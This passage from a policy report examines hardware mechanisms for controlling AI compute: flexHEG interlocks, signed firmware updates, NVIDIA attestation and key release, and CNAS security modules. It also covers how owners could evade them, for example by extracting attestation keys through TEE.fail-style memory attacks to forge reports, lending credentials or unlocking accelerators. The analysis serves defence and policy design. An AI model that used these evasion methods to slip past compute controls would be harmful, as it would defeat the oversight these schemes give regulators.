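| A single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Calculating statistics for a data set | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations, but their highest figure for such an operation is 11.4 per cent. They also generally divide the extra time by the longer total, which gives smaller percentages than dividing by the baseline. Hashing takes about 27 seconds for a single prompt and about 28 for 50 prompts, so the overhead is high for one prompt but is spread across a long conversation. When the training data fitted in protected memory, PAL\*M added almost nothing to the training time.

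PAL\*M's security depends on the H100 as well as the TDX processor. Its threat model excludes physical attacks and relies on other defences against side channels, such as secrets leaking through timing. The team checked its protocol with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, but modelled the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit. The experiments used one GPU, and proofs for training distributed across many machines remain future work.

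PAL\*M could help prevent the use of forbidden data, at least if the rule listed the permitted data sets. A developer could easily avoid a ban on particular data sets, because altering one record changes a data set's hash. PAL\*M also cannot stop a developer from running another program outside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest closing that gap by renewing an accelerator's operating licence only after auditors receive satisfactory evidence about its recent work.

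### The flexHEG processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would place a separate guarantee processor next to the accelerator. This processor would monitor the accelerator's work and could block a job that broke the rules. Both would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor's design would be open source, so that parties who distrust the accelerator's maker could examine it.

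Petrie and Aarne consider the most robust version to be what they call an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The processor can encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which gives the processor reliable information about which chips are working together. This would address the gap that Yin and Wang found in NVIDIA's attestation of shared networks.

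A limit on training compute shows how the interlocks would work together. Each one keeps a table of operation counts, as follows.

1. The operator switches the accelerator off long enough to clear its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID with a count of zero, and adds the accelerator's operations as they happen.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, its interlock attaches the whole table.
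4. The receiving interlock adds any new session IDs to its own table. For an ID it already has, it keeps the higher count.

The entries in the table add up to the number of operations that could have contributed to the data. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Even for a million accelerators, the table would take up only about 30 megabytes.

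A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new session as ordinary data. The interlock could require an auditor's signed statement about incoming data, or delay loading it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait between runs, a developer would have to wait more than two years to reach 10²⁷. The interlock could let in small amounts of data without these restrictions, provided it kept track of the total.

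More complex rules need more detail about the computation. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation and data transfer as it happens, while the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to check the declarations. They estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 kilobytes of records a second. A cluster of 100,000 would generate a gigabyte a second, so the processors would have to share the analysis. It is still a research question whether they could reliably recognise reinforcement learning, for example.

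#### Hardware and prototypes

Designers could reuse processors already inside the accelerator, since NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, which connects a server to the wider network, because a third party could modify or replace it. However, the controller would not sit on the NVLink connections between GPUs in the same server or rack, so it would need another way to check that traffic, such as reading GPU memory directly.

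The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use from the outside at high resolution. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware and can corroborate other evidence, but a power meter cannot block a job as an interlock could. They outline a $10 million to $100 million research programme to develop a working system. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit existing accelerators easily. Building the processor into new chips would take longer, roughly four to eight years before those chips displaced older ones in frontier AI development.

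WarpGuard, a later and separate project from 2026, is a prototype of one related function, checking which kernels a host launches. It has no guarantee processor.

### Changing the rules on chips already in use

Any of these policies would need updates to correct mistakes and keep up with new software. An update could work like this.

1. The authorising body writes the new rules, gives them a higher version number and an expiry date, and signs them. FlexHEG could require signatures from several parties.
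2. The owner downloads the update or receives it on a storage device.
3. The accelerator hashes the update and checks the signatures against the public keys it already holds. If several signatures are required, it counts each authorised signer only once.
4. It compares the version number with the minimum in its rollback-protected memory and rejects anything older.
5. It installs the update and restarts, and secure boot checks the firmware again. Once the new version works, the accelerator raises the stored minimum.
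6. It signs an attestation report containing the new version number and the verifier's nonce, which proves that the update is installed on that accelerator.
7. If no further update or extension arrives before the expiry date, the accelerator stops or falls back to a more restrictive set of rules.

The last step matters because an owner may prefer the old rules. Voluntary updates are enough if a customer or inspector only wants to know which policy a chip is running, since the attestation report shows it. To enforce a new restriction, the authorising body must make the old version stop working. Petrie and Aarne would do this by putting a minimum version number in each operating licence. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

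*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead proposes giving each update its own lifetime, measured by a clock on the device. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct errors quickly, and later ones might last longer. If the parties could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current version to prevent all the accelerators from stopping at once.

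Extensions create a loophole because some of the parties could sign a stricter update in public while secretly extending the old version for their own data centres. Attestation would expose this on any accelerator an inspector could reach, but a government might claim that some of its chips were lost. The paper suggests keeping the signing keys in devices that number everything they sign and will not issue conflicting versions, but it leaves the details to further research.

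#### Recovering from a bad update

Rollback protection makes mistakes harder to undo, because a chip that rejects old versions will also reject the last one that worked. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the previous version in spare memory and raising the minimum accepted version only after the new one has started correctly. If a fault appears later, the authorising body can sign the old rules again under a higher version number. This works only if the bad update has left the update mechanism intact; otherwise, someone may have to repair or replace each device.

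A permanent fallback policy could keep basic functions available after a failed or expired update. For example, it might always allow computations on small clusters. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers such a policy very difficult to build into early devices. Petrie and Aarne add that if the policy had a security flaw, nobody could fix the flaw without the users' cooperation.

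The owner could also be allowed to refuse any update that adds restrictions, so that the rules could only become looser. This would protect the owner from abusive new rules, but it would also let the owner refuse a security fix.

### When signature checking fails

All of these updates depend on the chip recognising a valid signature. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD about a flaw in how its Zen processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD fixed the flaw in December, and the two companies disclosed it on 3 February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that some information had already leaked in January through an update page run by the computer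 maker Asus.

The processors' signature check used an unsuitable function as its hash, according to a post on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2025). Microcode could therefore pass the check without AMD's approval. According to AMD's advisory, quoted in *AMD fixed a flaw that allowed to load malicious microcode* (Paganini, 2025), someone with administrator rights on a server could load malicious microcode and threaten the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. The server's operator has those rights, and SEV-SNP is supposed to keep the operator out of the virtual machine.

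The repair also depended on several companies. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that a complete fix requires a BIOS upgrade (new server firmware) from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. In a discussion archived by Openwall (2025), a participant asked whether an attacker could undo the fix by returning to an older version, which rollback protection is supposed to prevent, and the person who replied was not yet sure.

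A similar flaw in an accelerator's firmware could let its owner install a policy that accepts every program, or remove the licence check. A cloud provider that leaves its AMD servers unpatched risks losing customers who check attestation reports, but an owner who wants to escape a policy benefits from keeping the flaw. An expiry date might not force the owner to update, because altered firmware could skip the date check.

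## What would have to be added to today's confidential computing?

A machine's operator has no reason to install updates or leave protections on unless someone can withhold something the operator wants. Confidential computing already lets the owner of an AI model do this by encrypting the weights and releasing the decryption key only to an attested machine used by an approved party.

### Key release in NVIDIA's reference architecture

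Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's proprietary model on its own servers so that patient records stay on site, but the developer fears that the hospital's administrators could copy the weights. For this kind of situation, NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, a design for other companies to follow, which it last updated on 1 June 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes an exchange that would run as follows for the hospital.

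1. The developer builds and signs an image of the virtual machine, encrypts the model and writes a policy stating which hardware and software may receive the key. It stores the key and the policy in a key management service.
2. The hospital configures the server's firmware, assigns the GPUs, turns on their confidential mode and launches the virtual machine.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs, along with the virtual machine's own measurements, and ties it all to the nonce.
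4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and any GPU in an unapproved state.
5. A key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
6. The broker sends the key through a secure channel into the virtual machine, which decrypts the model in protected memory and starts answering requests.

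The identity check in step 5 is the closest this design comes to authorising a party. The container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* also includes identity in the attestation evidence.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists tests that an installer should run before relying on the container version. The installer alters the image, takes a GPU out of confidential mode, lets the supporting certificates expire, and tries to run a command inside the container from outside. Each attempt must "fail closed", meaning the system blocks it instead of continuing without protection.

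The key management service can be on the customer's premises. In the example in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix supplies both this service and the verifier. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not cover a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. A developer that distrusts the hospital's administrators should therefore keep both services under its own control.

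The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an earlier project with the startup Mithril Security that gave a model's owner some control after releasing the model. They packaged the model inside an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's own machine. The enclave reported how much the borrower used the model and contained an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. This proof of concept ran on ordinary processors, which limited its speed, and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

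### What a withheld key cannot stop

If the broker refuses the hospital's request, the hospital cannot run that developer's model, but its GPUs still work. The hospital can turn off confidential mode and run a model with public weights on the same GPUs.

Key release therefore controls access to models and data, not to computing power. NVIDIA presents the design as a way to protect the developer's intellectual property and the customer's data, and it suits that purpose. It could also help a government keep a particular dangerous model from unauthorised users, but it would not stop anyone from smuggling accelerators or computing with them.

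### Six additions needed to control computing power

#### A protected mode that the owner cannot switch off

In NVIDIA's design, the operator sets the GPU's confidential mode. A verifier can detect that the mode is off, but the GPU runs either way. To keep the mode on, a chipmaker could write firmware that ignores the operator's setting, or fix the setting with a fuse, much as AMD uses fuses to bind a processor to a server maker's key.

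An operating licence would not strictly need this mode, since firmware can count clock cycles without it. Rules about programs would need it, because the owner of an unprotected machine could replace a program after the verifier had approved it. Making the mode compulsory would slow lawful customers' work and deprive them of some features. NVIDIA's container profile requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode, and it does not support MIG or vGPU, two methods of dividing a GPU among several users.

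#### An accelerator that refuses unauthorised work

Accelerators already load firmware only if it has an accepted signature. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs also have a "ready" state, which the user can switch on after attestation. A chipmaker could change the firmware so that a GPU enters this state only after checking a signed authorisation, and could apply the same check in ordinary mode.

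Ansari rates licence checks of this kind as near-term if they build on commercial TEEs, but as "requires R&D" if they have to resist a state with physical access to the chips.

#### A report that ties the processor to its accelerators

NVIDIA and Intel both offer composite attestation, which checks the processor and the GPU together.

Using one nonce for both reports shows that both are recent, but not that the two chips are in the same machine, because a dishonest host could forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere. Approved software in the virtual machine largely prevents this by keeping an encrypted session with the GPU it checked. However, this works only if the processor protects that software, and the owner, who chooses the processor, could choose one that does not.

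A stronger attestation report would contain a list of the machine's components, signed by the processor and confirmed by each accelerator. TDISP, which lets the processor's side authenticate the GPU, could supply part of this.

The source of the reference values would have to change too. In NVIDIA's container design, the operator and the software supplier register them. That is reasonable between business partners, but under an authorisation scheme the operator would help decide which evidence about its own machine counts as correct.

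#### Party credentials that can be withdrawn quickly

The key broker checks the requester's identity, but the accelerator does not. Attestation also normally happens once, at start-up. If the developer withdraws the hospital's permission at noon, a virtual machine that received the key at nine can keep using the model until it restarts. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* provides for emergency disablement, but this only stops the release of further keys.

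For withdrawal of authorisation to take effect promptly, the accelerator itself would have to check the party's certificate and stop when the party's authorisation expired. The authorising body would then face the same trade-off over how long an authorisation should last as with operating licences.

#### Coverage of the network between chips

Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, but a tenant cannot verify how the operator has configured the switches inside the server. Even less evidence is available about connections between servers. Yin and Wang left InfiniBand, a type of network often used to connect AI servers, for later study. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes network connections between applications from its protection and requires applications to set up their own secure channels.

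For an inspector to determine how many servers were working together, the switches or the software controlling them would have to sign a description of the connections. Secure channels would not provide that information.

A scheme could also limit the connections themselves, but Ansari rates such on-chip limits as speculative. Developers are learning to train with less communication, and startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, so a network limit might still restrict the largest runs for some time.

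#### Support for older chips

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers list, among other combinations, B200 GPUs with AMD's Milan or Genoa processors, or with Intel's Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids. GPUs older than Hopper have no confidential mode and cannot produce the evidence that NVIDIA's design requires. NVIDIA could perhaps still add a licence check to the firmware of these older GPUs, but owners could decline the update.

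Many newer chips have the same problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. These GPUs support confidential mode, but their holders have no reason to install firmware that could lock them out. An authorisation scheme would probably have to tolerate such chips until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

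### An approved job on 64 accelerators

Suppose a firm rents eight servers, each with eight accelerators and all the additions, to train a model with an approved program. The authorising body has already vetted the firm and signed a certificate for its public key. It has also signed an operating licence for each accelerator and a policy that lists the program's measurement.

To start the job, each accelerator generates a random number. The firm signs one job request containing all 64 numbers and the program's measurement. If each number has 128 bits, together they take up only one kilobyte. The following checks then determine whether the job runs.

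| What has to be true | Who checks | What is signed, and by whom | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's firmware is genuine | Start-up code in each of the 64 accelerators | The firmware, by the chipmaker | Yes |
| The accelerator has a valid licence | Firmware in each accelerator | A licence for that device, by the authorising body | No |
| Each server runs the approved virtual machine and program | The verifier, for eight servers | A report, by the server's processor | Yes |
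| Each accelerator is genuine and in protected mode | The verifier, for 64 accelerators | A report, by the accelerator | Yes |
| The eight accelerators are in the server that claims them | The verifier, for eight servers | A list of components, by the processor and the accelerators | Partly, through composite attestation |
| The 64 accelerators are connected only to one another | The verifier | A description of the network, by attested control software | No |
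| The firm is approved and requested this job | The verifier | A certificate, by the authorising body, and the job request, by the firm | Partly, since a key broker can check identity |
| The current policy allows the program | The verifier | The policy, by the authorising body | Partly, since a model's owner can set a policy for its own key |
| The verifier has approved this job on this accelerator | Firmware in each accelerator | A job approval, by the verifier | No |
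| The server may receive the model's key, if the job uses an encrypted model | A key broker, for eight servers | The attestation result, by the verifier | Yes |

The verifier has to examine 72 attestation reports, eight from the processors and 64 from the accelerators. It then signs a job approval that names the 64 accelerators, repeats their random numbers and has an expiry date.

The accelerators need this approval because they cannot identify the program from the GPU code they receive. The verifier gets the program's measurement from the processor's report and can compare it with the policy. Today, if that check fails, the only consequence is that the firm does not receive a decryption key. If the accelerators required a job approval, a failed check would leave all 64 idle.

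The virtual machine must also block remote logins, as NVIDIA's container profile does. Otherwise the firm could pass every check with the approved program and then load a different one.

### Three ways the job could go wrong

#### The host turns protection off

If the cloud provider turns off protected mode on one server, it has to reset the GPUs for the change to take effect, so it cannot do this unnoticed in the middle of a run. Today, the verifier would detect the change in the next attestation reports, and the key broker would withhold the model's key from that server. A job that did not need a key could still run there.

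With the additions, the firmware in that server's eight accelerators would ignore the setting or refuse the job. The firm would then have to find another server or rearrange its training run for the remaining 56 accelerators.

#### An approved party lends its credential

If the firm lends its private key to a prohibited company, today's system does not detect it. The key broker receives a valid identity and releases the model. The additions would not detect it either, because the borrower's job request has a valid signature and the accelerators have valid licences.

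The authorising body could require firms to keep their private keys in security devices that never release them. The firm would then have to take part each time the borrower started a job. This would prevent careless sharing and some thefts, but an accomplice could still sign. As with subletting, the cloud provider would have the best chance of noticing this.

The signed job request would at least make it harder for the firm to deny its involvement. Once the authorising body learned of the arrangement, it could withdraw the firm's certificate and refuse to renew the job approval.

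#### The policy is out of date

Suppose the authorising body withdraws its approval of the training program, but one part of the system still has the old policy. Today only the verifier could detect this, and only if its administrators had updated its list. It would then reject the program the next time the firm started it, but any copy already running would continue.

With the additions, the accelerator's operating licence would set a minimum policy version. The accelerator would reject job approvals based on an older policy, even if the verifier's administrators had forgotten to update their list. But this protection would start only when the accelerator loaded its next licence.

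Out-of-date records can also stop a lawful job. If the provider updates the GPU driver on one server before the verifier has the new reference values, the verifier will reject that server, and the firm cannot start a job that needs all 64 accelerators. NVIDIA's change-control rules therefore require operators to update the reference values before they release keys to production systems. When the virtual machine's image changes, operators must also keep the old values in case they need to restore the previous image.

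### Where to enforce the rules

The checks that stop a job could run on the server's main processor, in the accelerator's firmware or on a separate security module attached to the accelerator.

| | Main processor | Accelerator firmware | Separate security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | A virtual machine | The accelerator | The accelerator |
| What it can check directly | The virtual machine and its program | Licences and job approvals | Licences, job approvals and the accelerator's firmware |
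| How an owner might avoid it | Put the accelerator in a different server | Exploit a firmware flaw | Attack the module or its connection to the accelerator |
| New hardware needed | None for attestation | Possibly none | A new chip or package |
| Effect on accelerators already sold | None once the owner moves them | Only if the owner installs the update | None |

The main processor can observe the program better than any other component, and its attestation already works. But it is a poor place to control accelerators, because the owner can use a different processor. It is better suited to supplying evidence to a verifier.

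Accelerator firmware is probably the quickest place to add a check that stops the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls this the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat it. A security module also has a single point of failure, but engineers can give it much simpler software than the rest of the accelerator and concentrate their defences around it.

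The paper's own solution, thousands of small security blocks, would take up little of the chip. Ansari says each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would contain fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but the blocks would be spread across the chip without a shared protective enclosure. Ansari favours an enclosed processor for verifying international agreements.

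Designers of a security module could start from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), a security assessment that Microsoft commissioned, describes how Caliptra gives a chip an identity, measures its code and authorises firmware updates. A module for operating licences would also need rules about the parties involved and a way to stop the accelerator.

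### The CNAS design and its timetable

A January 2024 CNAS report proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current operating licence. If any check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating.

Forced updates are an important part of this design. If engineers found a flaw in the firmware, the module would keep the chip unusable until the owner installed the corrected version. A flaw in the module's own signature check, like the one in AMD's processors, could still defeat the whole design.

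CNAS proposed introducing the controls in stages. Chipmakers would begin with firmware updates that added an early form of operating licence to exported chips, particularly those going to places with a high risk of diversion. Next they would make chips tamper-evident, so that an inspector could see whether someone had interfered with them. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings because the necessary defences depend on how the owner is likely to behave.

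CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of technical work. It expected hardware security to be the main difficulty and the other missing functions to need moderate effort. If the firms had started when the report appeared, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028.

NVIDIA has extended confidential computing since then. By August 2025, its release notes listed confidential modes for single Hopper, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA has since added encrypted NVLink for groups of Blackwell GPUs and the reference architecture for key release. Some of the literature is out of date. In April 2026, for example, Ansari wrote, relying on an older source, that confidential computing did not support jobs on several GPUs.

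These products supply much of the attestation in the CNAS design, but none of the features NVIDIA describes prevents a GPU's owner from running work on it without a licence. NVIDIA's threat model also still excludes physical attacks, so the products do not show progress on the part CNAS considered hardest.

The earliest date has passed without a finished module, and the latest is still 15 months away. CNAS estimated how long the work would take, not when firms would begin, so this does not show that it was too optimistic. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed a further four years after development for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. On this timetable, if firms began in October 2026, they would finish the design between April 2028 and October 2030, and the chips would be in wide use between April 2032 and October 2034.

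## Would it hold against someone with physical access to the chip?

Cloud providers usually guard the buildings that hold their customers' data, and confidential computing depends on that security to keep people with tools away from the circuit boards. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and round-the-clock surveillance, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

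An authorisation scheme has to work even when the adversary owns the building where the accelerators are kept. The adversary can take as long as they need to dismantle a server, and if they ruin one accelerator while learning how to unlock it, they can try again on another.

### Three kinds of owner

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. It defines three adversarial settings, which differ in how much the chip's owner will spend and whether the owner minds being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reproduces the definitions. The table's examples are illustrative, and its last column pairs each setting with a stage of CNAS's proposed rollout.

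| Setting | How the owner behaves | Example | What the scheme needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on attacks and is very averse to discovery | A large cloud company in the country that makes the rules | Licence checks in firmware, backed by ordinary legal penalties |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid being caught | A firm secretly breaking an agreement it has signed | Tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections |
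| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and does not care who finds out | A hostile state, or a smuggler's customer whom inspectors cannot reach | Chips that stay locked whatever the owner does to them |

Seals and inspections deter an owner who fears discovery, but they are useless if the inspectors do not know where the chip is. A single resale can therefore move a smuggled accelerator from the first setting to the third. A scheme meant to stop smuggling needs the strongest protection, even if the weakest would be enough for nearly all lawful owners.

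CNAS recommended a staged rollout in which the US government would vary export licences by destination and by each chip's security features. It also recommended red-team exercises and payments for reported flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of today's AI chips.

### The trade-off in server memory

Someone who taps the connection between a confidential virtual machine's processor and its memory chips sees only encrypted data (ciphertext). How much the ciphertext reveals depends on the design. In Intel's SGX processors for personal computers, the encryption varied with every write, so the same data looked different each time. Those processors also detected when memory had been altered (integrity protection) or when old contents had been put back in place of new ones (replay protection). These features require the processor to keep fetching and updating extra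 values stored for each piece of memory.

In *Poster*, a short account of their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain that Intel raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte when it moved to servers, because server customers needed far more. In exchange, Intel gave up integrity and replay protection on the server chips.

They also use deterministic encryption, which means that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, an observer sees only two ciphertexts there, rather than a new one after every write. Once the observer learns what one of them means, they can read every later answer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this property as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025.

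The trade-off was reasonable for guarded data centres, since it made encryption practical for whole virtual machines and weakened it mainly against intruders. But it is hard to reverse, because Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair its memory encryption through a microcode update, so a fix would require new hardware. Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued the stronger design partly because of its performance, and considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

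### TEE.fail and related attacks

The TEE.fail team, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed its results in October 2025. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it available second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could carry out the attack, and according to the Ritual engineer's post, it takes about 15 minutes.

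The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign a report describing software that never ran. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration in which a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating.

The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without any protection. It could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as its own, so it did not need a key from the GPU. Only trustworthy software in the virtual machine ties a GPU to a particular server, and an attacker can forge a processor report to make it look as if that software is running when it is not.

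The result for AMD was narrower. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the team recovered customer keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key the chip uses to sign its reports. Intel's attestation keys were more exposed because, as Sakurai explains, SGX and TDX hold them in main memory.

Three other findings show that TEE.fail was not an isolated case:

- WireTap, disclosed a month earlier, obtained a signing key from SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory, also for less than $1,000.
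- Battering RAM exposed secrets on the same generation of Intel servers but, like WireTap, did not work on the newer DDR5 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret behind the report keys of AMD's Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, and could then forge reports for any firmware version.

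The Milan result undermines AMD's version-dependent report keys, because a Milan report showing the latest firmware is no longer good evidence that the chip runs that firmware.

#### The chipmakers' position

Both companies responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 and fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors as affected, and says the research does not change Intel's view that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

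This position is defensible for a product that customers use in guarded data centres, provided they understand that they are still trusting the data centre's physical security. It is much less useful for authorisation, because the scheme has to restrain the person with physical access. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks on its GPUs, so no part of the rented server is guaranteed to withstand a physical attack by its owner.

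### Forging a report and unlocking a chip

Suppose a smuggling network buys one genuine Intel server and extracts its attestation key. The network can then sign reports that make other machines appear to be patched servers running approved software. If the authorising body issued operating licences based on these reports, one stolen key might help the network obtain licences for 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers. This could continue until somebody noticed and revoked the key.

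Intel's certificate links the stolen key to the identifier of the processor it came from, so all 1,250 servers would appear to contain the same processor. A verifier that counted the accelerators attached to each processor could notice this fairly soon, but one that checked only signatures would not. The network could spread its requests across more keys by extracting them from other servers, reusing its equipment each time.

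None of this unlocks an accelerator, because a key taken from an Intel server cannot sign an operating licence. An owner who cannot obtain a licence still has to alter the accelerator itself.

| | Forging a report | Unlocking an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The secret key of one genuine machine | A change to the accelerator's firmware or circuits |
| How far one success spreads | To many machines, until someone revokes the key | To one chip if the change is physical, but possibly to every chip of that model if it exploits a software flaw |
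| What the authorising body can do afterwards | Revoke the key and refuse new licences | Very little, because the chip no longer needs a licence |
| Public evidence | TEE.fail, WireTap and the Milan attack | No test on a commercial accelerator with such a lock, since none is on sale |

TEE.fail therefore shows that the authorising body should not rely on attestation reports alone when it decides who gets an operating licence, but it does not show that the licences themselves would fail. Rules about programs are more vulnerable, because they depend on a verifier that could accept forged reports.

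Having to alter chips one at a time may not be much of an obstacle either. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. If a skilled worker needed a day to unlock one accelerator, 40 workers could unlock 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. It is not known whether anyone could do it in a day. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion beams used for such work are getting cheaper, but the circuits are becoming smaller and harder to reach.

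### Possible defences

The defences differ in whether they protect the evidence a chip gives to others or the lock on the chip itself, and in how soon anyone could use them.

| Defence | Maturity | Cost | Cooling and repair | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known processors | Prototypes and some products | Milliseconds per check, plus record-keeping | No effect on cooling, but a replacement processor needs a new entry | Suitable |
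| Key revocation | In use | Low | No effect | Suitable |
| Tamper-evident seals with inspections | Existing methods, not extensively tested on AI accelerators | Mostly inspectors' time | Repairs break the seals | Suitable if the owner presents them for sealing |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Commercial for security modules, research for accelerators | No established price | Must let out a great deal of heat and keeps the owner's technicians out | Perhaps, around a whole server or rack |
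| Embedded off-switch | Design on paper | About 0.5 per cent of the chip's area, plus design work | No enclosure needed, but a faulty lock could disable the chip | Unsuitable |

#### Lists of known processors

After TEE.fail, several blockchain networks that had admitted any machine with a valid report began to admit only machines they knew. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

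TEE Anchor, developed by Sakurai at the Japanese firm Acompany, is a general version of this idea. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier checks the chipmaker's signature on the report and the organisation's signature on the identifier. If an attacker extracts a key from his own server, his forged reports fail because the organisation has not signed the identifier of that server's processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines in Sakurai's tests. The tool also supports SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation.

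Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only SGX and TDX. The Ritual engineer described the tools for it as unreleased, but by September 2026 Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping the feature with its attestation software. AMD's VLEK already ties a report to a cloud provider, but other organisations apparently cannot enrol. A group project called Proof of Cloud has witnesses check each processor in person, which works for a small network but not for a large fleet.

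These lists work only if whoever signs them is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, but in an authorisation scheme a dishonest owner could put his servers on the list and then attack them. The authorising body, or a cloud provider it trusted, would therefore have to keep the list. Whoever kept it would also need to learn when a server had left the building, through an inspection or a location check.

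#### Revoking stolen keys

A chipmaker can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers and reports the theft, and it may then take time to act. With TEE Anchor, the organisation can withdraw its own certificate for a machine without waiting for the chipmaker, and consulting the list of withdrawn certificates adds less than a millisecond to each check. A factory reset also gives an Intel server a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer match.

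The weak point is detecting forged reports, because each one looks correct by itself. A reset also leaves the hardware vulnerable, so an owner who extracted one key can extract the next. On Milan, even a firmware update probably could not restore confidence in a chip whose root secret had leaked, because that secret is part of the hardware.

Revocation is most useful against someone who will need approval again. An operating licence expires and has to be renewed, but an owner who has already removed the licence check can ignore the revocation.

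#### Seals and inspections

A manufacturer could make an accelerator tamper-evident by mounting it so that nobody can take it apart and reassemble it without leaving marks.

An inspector would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 of his 10,000 accelerators. If the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

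That would deter most owners who fear being caught. The calculation assumes that the marks are always visible and that the owner shows the inspector all his chips. If he hides the 100 altered ones in another building, the inspector needs an accurate register to notice that they are missing.

An honest technician who replaces a part also breaks the seal, so owners would need approved technicians who could reseal the accelerator and record the work. Older accelerators could in principle be sealed too, but the seal would only reveal later tampering. Someone would have to examine each chip before sealing it to check that the owner hadn't already altered it.

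#### Enclosures that respond to tampering

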